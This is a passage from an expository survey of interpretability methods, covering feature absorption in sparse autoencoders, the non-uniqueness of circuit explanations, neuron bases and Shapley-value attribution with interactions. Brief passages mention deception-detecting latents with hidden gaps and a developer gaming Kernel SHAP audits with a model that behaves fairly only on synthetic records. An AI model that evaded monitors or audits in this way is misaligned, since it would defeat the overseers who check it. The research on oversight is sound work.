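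*Feature absorption* is more troublesome. Another dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which activates its own latent instead, although the model can spell the word. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model's score for S fell relative to the other letters. Shi and colleagues put the drop at more than 6 points, compared with less than 0.5 for any other latent. The effect disappeared once Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, so that latent had absorbed part of the more general concept.

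A small calculation shows why training encourages this. Suppose 20% of words begin with S but are not "short", another 5% are "short", and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". In the natural dictionary, latent 1 adds $w_1$ and latent 2 adds $w_2$, so "short" needs both. In the absorbing dictionary, latent 2 adds $w_1 + w_2$ and latent 1 stays silent on "short". Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the average penalty is $0.20 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.30$ for the first and $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$ for the second. (If every latent's direction must have length 1, absorption costs 0.27, which is still cheaper.)

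This doesn't prove that absorption occurs in every trained dictionary. But in an experiment with four known features, Chanin and colleagues recovered all four when they occurred independently, and found absorption when one feature occurred only together with another. Real concepts are often related this way. For example, every instance of "short" is also a word beginning with S.

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a word's first letter from the activations. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified words for which all the main latents for that letter were inactive and one other latent had a dominant effect on the spelling. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries.

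That figure depends on three thresholds set by hand, and nobody has estimated how many cases are false alarms. It also covers only first-letter spelling, and the test stops working from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onward, where the letter information has moved to a different token. Chanin and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because their test misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed concept.

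An explanation that lists active latents will include "starts with S" for most S-words but omit it for "short", although the first letter matters in both cases. A latent used to detect deception could have similar gaps, and no list of its strongest examples would reveal them.

One response is to build several levels of detail into the dictionary. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder trains nested dictionaries together, so that the first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own and later ones add detail. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that this nesting substantially reduces absorption and splitting. Shi and colleagues point out that it builds a hierarchy into the dictionary in advance, which doesn't show that the network uses one.

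Martin-Linares and Ling also looked for latents that stay useful when training restarts. Over seven rounds with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, they repeatedly kept the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions and retrained the rest. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds. Only those in the smallest nested dictionary were eligible, so the other latents were not necessarily all unstable. Each round also copied part of the selected latents into the next, so the 197 did not all reappear independently.

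### What would canonical units be?

If some dictionary size were the right one, its latents would be the network's natural parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such parts *canonical* if the set is unique and complete and its members are atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller parts.

To test whether dictionaries were complete, Leask and colleagues trained eight on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and examined two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction had added new information, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller dictionary already contained in similar form. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768, including one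 for the phrase "make sure". Shi and colleagues report that adding all such latents to a smaller dictionary reduces its reconstruction error by about 10%. The small dictionaries were incomplete because they had missed some information altogether.

The latents in larger dictionaries could be broken into simpler parts, so they were not atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, to see whether it could build them from 2,304 simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. On average, each latent used about four parts, and together the parts accounted for 55% of the variation among the directions. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent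 from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents uses two of them to represent a blue square, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a separate latent for each combination, so it uses only one, and the sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary. Now suppose the network's output depends on colour alone. With six latents, an explanation attributes the output for every blue shape to "blue". With nine, it attributes the output to "blue square", "blue circle" or "blue triangle", and a reader who sees only one such explanation can't tell that the shape was irrelevant.

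Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete set of atomic units, and advise trying several sizes to find the best one for the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist at all. Shi and colleagues note that the evidence is weaker on that question, because the second autoencoder broke down the directions in the dictionary without testing how the network uses them. GPT-2 may use the Einstein direction as a single unit even if it is close to a sum of other directions.

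Retraining a dictionary of the same size had a smaller effect. Between two dictionaries of 3,072 latents trained with different random seeds, 94% of the latents in the first had a close match in the second. Changing the size can alter the latents much more than retraining does. Shi and colleagues also describe studies in which individual directions varied between training runs, but groups of them still covered the same region of the activation space. In those cases, the division of the region into latents is partly arbitrary.

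### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If the trouble lies with autoencoders, a full search of a network might still turn up one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They call an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria.

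Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. They ran every possible sub-network, or *circuit*, by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

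One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on", and an OR gate if we count anything above 0. The neuron computes the same sum in both cases, and its interpretation depends on where we set the threshold.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these involve different intermediate steps. To check whether a group of neurons carries out a step, they replaced its activations with those from another input and saw whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried passed this test every time, and together they matched the network in 159 different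 ways.

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The figures for the first approach are undercounts because that search skipped the largest circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped being statistically significant beyond four functions. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Large language models might behave differently, but nobody can search one exhaustively to find out.

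If two researchers used the same criteria and each stopped at the first explanation that passed, they could publish different algorithms for the same network. This would be instability, because neither the question nor the network would have changed, and unlike sampling noise, it would not shrink with more computation. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one algorithm in these experiments either.

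Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. If someone only wants to predict or control the network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting a circuit needs to know about the other circuits that can produce it, because one of them may act as a backup.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that there is one right answer. They hold that a network's internal computation already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. They therefore distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory* faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the network's activations at each layer.

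This standard would rule out a circuit that gets the right outputs through different steps from the network's. It may still leave more than one explanation, since the two XOR algorithms also passed a test of intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. That should eliminate many candidates. But the more an explanation has to account for, the closer it comes to a copy of the network, which we already have. A shorter explanation has to leave something out, and choosing what to leave out means choosing a level of detail again.

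### The case for neurons

Some researchers now argue that the field gave up on neurons too soon. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that split each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

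An important advantage of neurons is that nobody has to choose a dictionary size. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one has neurons for many specific kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting, where a larger autoencoder splits a latent while the network stays the same. Here, though, the network has changed, so the explanation should change too.

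Interpreting a neuron still involves a judgement about detail. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata sees this as one function that broadened, though a stricter reader might count two. Another neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages and steam engines, so its description depends on how weak a response we include. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on such thresholds, and considers it more important to find out why particular things share a neuron.

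The answer may also depend on whether we ask what activates a neuron or what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two have little in common besides the name, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". When Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

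A readable description doesn't show that a unit is the right one. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which people looked for patterns in sets of sentences that most strongly activated either a single coordinate or a random direction in the language model BERT. People found patterns in 80% of the sets for single coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions. The tests in which Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers are therefore better evidence than descriptions alone.

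Even if every neuron is readable, an explanation may need very many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this on 23 open models by counting how many neurons each model must keep per token to leave its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Nobody can read a list that long, so someone has to group the neurons, which again means choosing how to divide the factors. As with merged input features, a group may not get the credit that its members had separately.

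A few neurons are enough for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Selected neurons were also about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

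### Several levels at once

Perhaps there is no single right level because different levels answer different questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. "It computes XOR", "it checks for at least one but not both" and a table of weights could all be correct descriptions of the small network. Similarly, one latent for L is enough to study spelling, but a study of capital letters needs two.

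Differences in level of detail don't account for every disagreement. The competing explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted were at the same level and answered the same question, so a difference in level can't reconcile them. Absorption isn't just a choice of level either. If a latent labelled "starts with S" doesn't activate on "short", its label is wrong for that word, however coarse or fine the rest of the dictionary is.

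A better choice of internal parts also does not settle how to divide credit among them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to latents, and most of the links it measured between the attributions and the effects of changing those latents were too weak to distinguish from chance.

Two leading research teams have moved away from seeking one complete account of a neural network. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now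 gives more weight to safety work that could bring benefits immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside, and investigators need to find out why models misbehaved. These reasons don't show that a complete account is impossible, but someone who needs to know whether a model understood that an action was forbidden can look for evidence of that without first identifying every component that took part.

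## What happens to an explanation when factors act together?

Merging an applicant's two savings accounts moved credit from income to savings only because those factors interact. Interaction also causes problems when the features stay the same, because models that work very differently can have the same list of shares.

### AND, OR and XOR

Suppose a lender considers two facts about each applicant: whether she has a steady job ($a$) and whether she has a guarantor ($b$), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Under an AND rule she needs both to get the loan, and under an OR rule either is enough. A third rule, XOR, returns 1 if exactly one feature is 1. That would be an odd way to lend money, but it suits a fraud check that flags an application when one form shows a new address and the other doesn't. The table explains the score at $(1, 1)$ with $(0, 0)$ as the reference:

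| Rule | Neither | Only $a$ | Only $b$ | Both | Shapley values | Removing one at a time | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | −2 |

"Removing one at a time" means setting one feature back to 0, leaving the other at 1, and noting how far the score falls. The last column is the *interaction term*, the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

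$$I_{ab} = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

For the linear model $3a + b$ it is $4 - 3 - 1 + 0 = 0$.

AND and OR have the same Shapley values, so an applicant who reads (1/2, 1/2) can't tell what would happen if she lost her job. She would keep the loan under OR, because the guarantor is sufficient, but lose it under AND, because the job is necessary. With XOR, each feature adds 1 if it switches first and subtracts 1 if it switches second, so both Shapley values are zero. A model that ignores both features also gets (0, 0), although changing either feature under XOR would flip the result.

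Removing one feature at a time distinguishes the three rules, but the results are misleading if read as each feature's share of the score. Under AND they add up to 2 when the score is 1, and under OR they are both 0, as if neither feature mattered. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, prove that the same two errors occur with evidence about whether a borrower will default. They measure how much evidence each part of a credit record adds once the lender knows the rest. If a record contains the same missed payment twice, neither copy adds anything, however informative the missed payment is. If two facts are informative only in combination, each gets credit for all the evidence, so the total is twice what it should be.

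In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested explanations on language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The models read short patient notes and a planted rule. One rule was to classify a case as needing immediate care if the note contained either of two code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", and another required both words. Delaunay had written the rules and so knew which words an explanation should rank first.

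Under the AND rule, every method ranked the code words at the top almost every time, with a precision of 0.96 or 0.97. Under the two-word OR rule, precision fell to 0.64 for the method that removes one word at a time and 0.74 for LIME, while Kernel SHAP stayed above 0.96. But Kernel SHAP gave the two words similar credit under both rules, so its list couldn't show whether the rule was AND or OR. Delaunay explained at most six cases per rule and model, and only cases where the model had followed the rule.

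Redundancy also hid the important words when there was no planted rule. One invented note described a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and a model put the probability that he needed immediate care at 0.987. Removing any single word changed this by less than 0.01, because the remaining symptoms still pointed to a stroke. The five words with the largest effects therefore included "glasses" and "insistence", from sentences about his reading glasses and a worried relative. Kernel SHAP, which also removes many words together, ranked "slurred" first.

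### Can a joint effect be divided?

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that when causes interact, there is no unique way to divide their effect among them. He compared asking how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment to dividing the credit for a wall. If two people both lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't divide the credit by counting, because neither would have built any wall alone. The philosopher Elliott Sober later developed the argument, saying that we can assign shares to causes when their effects add up, but not when the effect of one depends on the other.

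The AND rule is an example of the mortar case. Shapley values do give a unique answer, since only one division satisfies all of Shapley's axioms, but Kumar and colleagues point out how much this depends on the additivity axiom. This axiom says that the shares for the sum of two games must be the sums of the shares for each game. They quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who call it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the others. The axiom is natural for models that are sums, but much less so for a model that multiplies its features. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share, whatever its size. If two features are 10 and 0.1, the score is 1 and each feature gets half of it.

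An equal split can also conflict with how people explain things. Kumar and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton about a species of beetle that grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. When people are asked why one beetle has longer wings than another, they prefer to mention the temperature, even if they know which mutation the beetle has. The other mutation could have replaced that one, but nothing could have replaced the temperature. If a beetle with one mutation is compared with a beetle that has neither the mutation nor the right temperature, the mutation and the temperature each get a Shapley value of 1/2, which doesn't reflect this difference.

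An equal split is still useful when two people who earned a bonus together have to divide it, and Shapley's rule is a fair way to do that. But people who read an explanation of a model usually want to know what the model does. Under AND, the model grants the loan only when both conditions are met, so it would be wrong to say that the job produced half of the loan.

### When a third factor reverses the direction

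Interaction can also change whether a feature counts for or against someone. Let the score be $f = a(2c - 1)$, where $a$ is 1 if the applicant has a long credit history, $c$ is 1 if she uses little of her available credit, and each is 0 otherwise. A long history helps her if $c = 1$, because the score is then $a$, and hurts her if $c = 0$, because the score is then $-a$.

For an applicant at $(1, 1)$ and the reference $(0, 0)$, switching $a$ first lowers the score to −1, and switching $c$ then raises it to 1. If $c$ switches first, the score stays at 0 until $a$ raises it to 1. The contributions of $a$ are therefore −1 and +1, which average 0, while those of $c$ are 2 and 0, which average 1. In the list, her long history appears to make no difference, although her score would be 0 instead of 1 without it. For an applicant who has a long history but uses a lot of credit, the same reference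 gives $a$ a share of −1.

Sudjianto and Burakov built such an effect into simulated credit records, where the age of a credit file could help or hurt an applicant, depending on credit use. The traditional measure in credit scoring, *weight of evidence*, compares how common a characteristic is among people who default and people who don't. It assigns each characteristic one value for the whole population, and it often missed the effect. Their conditional version measures how much learning the file's age changes the odds of default once the rest of the record is known, and it recovered the reversal when the underlying model was accurate. However, it describes evidence about default, not how a particular model computes its score, and the researchers say a bank can't give it as the reason for a refusal.

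### Interaction depends on the scale

Two factors may interact on one scale but not on another. Suppose a model's score is the product of two features, the input is $(2, 2)$ and the reference is $(1, 1)$. The interaction term is $4 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$. If we explain the base-2 logarithm of the score instead, the interaction term is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$.

The same thing can happen when a model converts log-odds into a probability. Delaunay gives an illustration in which two cues support the same answer and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. (These are invented figures, not measurements.) If we add the assumption that the second cue is also worth 1.7, the full comparison is:

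| Cues present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| One | 2.8 | 0.943 |
| Neither | 1.1 | 0.750 |

The cues don't interact on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale their interaction is about −0.15. They look partly redundant there because the probability is already so close to 1 that the second cue can't raise it much. Someone who removes one cue will see the probability drop by less than 0.05 and may conclude that the cue hardly matters.

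Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. If we replace the scores 0 and 1 in the AND table with any two other numbers, using the larger one for 1, the interaction term is the larger number minus the smaller, which is always positive. For OR and XOR, the interaction term is always negative. A reversal like the one in $a(2c - 1)$ also remains, because an increasing scale never turns a rise into a fall.

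Delaunay tested how the choice of scale affects results by calculating interactions for the planted rules among the five words that a first explanation had ranked highest. For the two-word OR rule, the calculation found the right pair of words with the right sign in 88% of cases on the probability scale and 98% on the log-odds scale. For the AND rule, the probability scale did better, with 100% compared with 91% for log-odds. Delaunay attributes the AND result to probabilities close to zero, where log-odds are extreme and tiny differences turn into noise. On ordinary text, switching to log-odds did not consistently improve the results.

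That seems to require knowing the rule before choosing the scale. But given two candidate words from an explanation, four runs of the model are enough to compute their interaction term with all other words absent. In Delaunay's test, the term's sign distinguished OR from AND at least 98% of the time on either scale.

The scale also matters when a method averages over the possible values of a missing feature. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, the log-odds of default are 0 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the missing feature's value. The average log-odds are 2. If we instead average the two probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, and convert the result back to log-odds, we get 1.05. Someone who explains a credit model has to decide which average to take.

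### When features move together

Features can also be linked in the data when they don't interact in the model at all. Take the two databases that record the same debt again, so that $b$ always equals $a$, and let the model be $f = a$. How much credit $b$ gets depends on what a method does with an absent feature. There are two main choices:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

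Here $x_S$ stands for the applicant's values for the features in $S$, $X$ is a record drawn from the population, and $X_{\bar S}$ is the part of that record outside $S$. The first formula fills in the features outside $S$ without regard to the applicant's values for those in $S$. The second draws them only from people who share those values, so it preserves the correlation.

With a starting score of 0, independent replacement gives shares of $(1, 0)$. The conditional method infers each debt record from the other, so the score is 1 with $a$ alone, $b$ alone or both. These scores match the OR row in the first table, with shares of (1/2, 1/2) and an interaction of −1, so the correlation makes a model with one relevant feature look like a model with two redundant ones.

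Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent. Kernel SHAP replaces features independently, although Kumar and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee's own definition is the conditional one.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither independent replacement nor the conditional method is better in general. Independent replacement is "true to the model" because a feature that the model never uses gets no credit. The conditional method is "true to the data" because it spreads credit among features that carry the same information. Their example is the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, where each feature averages 0. Independent replacement gives shares of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are normally distributed with equal spread and correlation $\rho$, the conditional shares are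 $1$, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. As the correlation approaches 1, the shares of $x_2$ and $x_3$ both approach 2.5, although the model gives $x_3$ 50% more weight than $x_2$.

Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). Independent replacement gave BMI no credit. The conditional method gave BMI some credit because BMI is correlated with features the model uses, and it reduced the credit given to those features. That would confuse someone who wants to know which features the model uses. But if the excluded feature were race, an auditor might want to know that the model was using other features as a substitute.

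Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments meant to show when each choice is useful. In the first, they trained a model on data from a lending site, ranked the features behind each applicant's predicted risk of default, and reset up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The ranking from independent replacement reduced the predicted risk much faster. This isn't surprising, because in such a model a feature's share under independent replacement equals the change in log-odds when that feature is reset to its average. The test illustrates well what the shares mean, but it is weak evidence that they help applicants, who often can't change one feature without changing related ones.

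The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a response to a drug by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, and then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than independent replacement did, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out in favour of a correlated one. Independent replacement improved when they used a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. A scientist who wants to find causes might therefore change the model instead of the explanation method.

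Replacing features independently can produce records that nobody could have. Credit utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing it separately could give someone who owes £2,000 on a £4,000 limit a utilization of 10% instead of 50%. The model has never seen such a record, so its score for it may be meaningless. Kumar and colleagues describe how a dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the artificial records that Kernel SHAP uses. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid impossible combinations by treating balance, limit and utilization as one feature, but this brings back the problem of how to group features.

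The conditional method avoids impossible records but has to estimate how each of the $2^d$ groups of features predicts the rest. Its shares also depend on which features someone includes, even if the model ignores the extra ones. When the moving company's four kinds of applicant were equally common, "male" and "good lifter" each got 0.375. If the records also include the title "Mr", which every man uses and no woman does, a formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for duplicate features gives 0.417 to "good lifter" and 0.167 each to "male" and "Mr". The company makes the same decisions, but "male" now appears less than half as important, and even the combined share of "male" and "Mr" is lower than the share "male" had before.

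Another option is to use causal knowledge. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Christopher Frye and others to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the model $f = a$ with $b = a$, this gives $(1, 0)$ if $a$ causes $b$, but $(0, 1)$ if $b$ causes $a$, so all the credit can go to a feature that the model never uses. That may be the right answer for someone who wants to change the outcome in the world and knows which feature is the cause.

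### Reporting the interactions too

Since the trouble comes from squeezing joint effects into single shares, an obvious remedy is to report the joint effects separately. For more than two features, the *Shapley interaction index* averages the interaction term for a pair over groups of the other features:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\bigr]$$

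Interactions can involve more than two features, so Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define *n-Shapley values*, which give a number to every group of up to $n$ features. With $n = 1$ they are the ordinary Shapley values. With $n = 2$, each pair gets its interaction index, and each feature gives back half of every interaction it takes part in:

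$$\Phi_i = \phi_i - \tfrac12 \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta_{ij}$$

The rules from the first table then look like this:

| Rule | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | $a$ and $b$ together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

All three are now different, and each row shows how its rule works. Under AND, neither feature does anything alone. Under OR, either feature is enough, and the −1 corrects for counting the loan twice. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, with independent replacement, the explanation describes the model exactly if $n$ is at least the size of the model's largest interaction. If $n$ is smaller, different models can share an explanation, and a feature can get zero because its interactions cancel. For $f = ab - ac$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ with zeros as the reference, the ordinary Shapley value of $a$ is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$, although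 both terms of $f$ contain $a$.

The amount of computation rises quickly with $n$. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in all. High-order interactions are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard-like functions, where only the combination of all the relevant features matters. With up to a million samples, they could measure a three-feature interaction precisely but could only detect that a seven-feature interaction was present. With too few samples, the estimates included lower-order effects that weren't there.

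Von Luxburg reached a pessimistic conclusion in a 2023 talk, according to a summary by Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog. The guarantees hold for simple models that hardly need explaining. For a deep network, a single Shapley value averages over billions of combinations, and a complete list of interactions would be unreadable. This is a strong argument against the idea that one short list can describe any model, but a weaker one against explanations in general, as Bordt and von Luxburg's results show. They found very high-order interactions in a classifier that labels each case by looking up the most similar past cases. Anyone can understand its decision by looking at those cases, even if a list of features describes it badly.

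Other researchers hope that most interactions in real models are close to zero, so that a method only has to find the few that matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for them in language models by masking many combinations of words and recording the output. They write the score as

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

where $S$ is the set of words that remain and $F(T)$ is the coefficient for a group of words $T$. If few coefficients are large, an algorithm borrowed from error-correcting codes can find them without trying every group. Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 features, while SPEX handles about 1,000.

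A film review with the phrase "Her acting never fails to impress" shows why it helps to measure how words interact. Methods that assign one number per word give both "never" and "fails" positive credit, as if each were praise. SPEX identifies the two words as a pair. In a harder case, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading *away* from five people tied to the track. When asked whether it was true that you should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar wording of the original puzzle.

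Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words are removed. On long inputs, SPEX scored up to about 20% higher on this measure than single-feature methods. But the test removes half the words on average, so it reflects the model's behaviour on badly damaged text more than on sentences close to the original. SPEX can also fail when many interactions matter, and each explanation requires running the model tens of thousands of times.

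Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a large group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In tests on 20 examples each from film reviews and image captions, dropping one word from an important group left another important group over 80% of the time. Decision trees suit this pattern because they are good at building large combinations from smaller ones, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. The explanations were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a linear model with one weight per feature.

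The shortcut should work better for some rules than for others. In the formula above, AND has coefficients of size 1/4 for $a$, for $b$ and for the pair, so the search can find the pair through the single features. XOR has a coefficient of size 1/2 for the pair and none for either feature alone, so the single features don't help the search find the pair. This hardly matters if language models rarely use rules like XOR, but a method that relies on the pattern will have difficulty finding exceptions to it.

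Delaunay tested whether readers benefit from seeing interactions by having four language models predict another model's decisions in 55 cases with planted rules. The best of them got 80% right with ordinary Shapley values alone and 98% when the interaction signs were added. A second model also improved greatly, but a third gained less than two percentage points and the fourth did not improve. The signs helped most with notes that contained only one of the two words required by an AND rule, and there were only ten of those. People might do better or worse than the language models did.

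### When one part covers for another

Redundancy also hides what parts of a language model do. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that a few attention heads, which move information between words, copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they switched these heads off, other heads that had contributed little took over, and the model could still do the task. A year later Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers could also compensate for one another. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, and others call it *self-repair*.

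A toy version is $f = a + (1 - a)b$, where $a$ is the main head and $b$ is a backup that acts only if $a$ is off. With both heads available, the main head produces the whole score, so measuring each head's contribution to the output gives $(1, 0)$. Removing one head at a time gives $(0, 0)$, because the backup replaces the main head, and removing the backup changes nothing while the main head is on. Shapley values give $(1/2, 1/2)$. Each pair is the answer to a reasonable question about the network, but only the first shows which head produced the score.

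The toy function has the same table as OR, so nobody can tell from the outputs alone whether one head is a backup that starts working only when the other is switched off, or whether both always do the same job. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features and searched for interactions while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers, and accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than a method that scored each head separately. Their method helps to find heads that are safe to remove together. To learn whether one of those heads is a backup, a researcher would also have to record what it does before and after the other is switched off.

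## Why does the purpose decide whether an explanation is any good?

A researcher who wants to know which attention head produced a score needs to divide credit among the heads differently from one who wants to know which head she can safely remove. Whether an explanation of a refused loan is any good also depends on its purpose.

### One refusal, four purposes

Suppose a bank scores its applicants with the formula

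$$\text{score} = \text{income} - 2 \times \text{debt} - 5w$$

where income and debt are in thousands of pounds and $w$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 20. (Few banks would use sex so openly, but it keeps the example short.) An applicant who earns £30,000 and has £4,000 of card debt on file scores $30 - 8 - 5 = 17$, so the bank refuses her.

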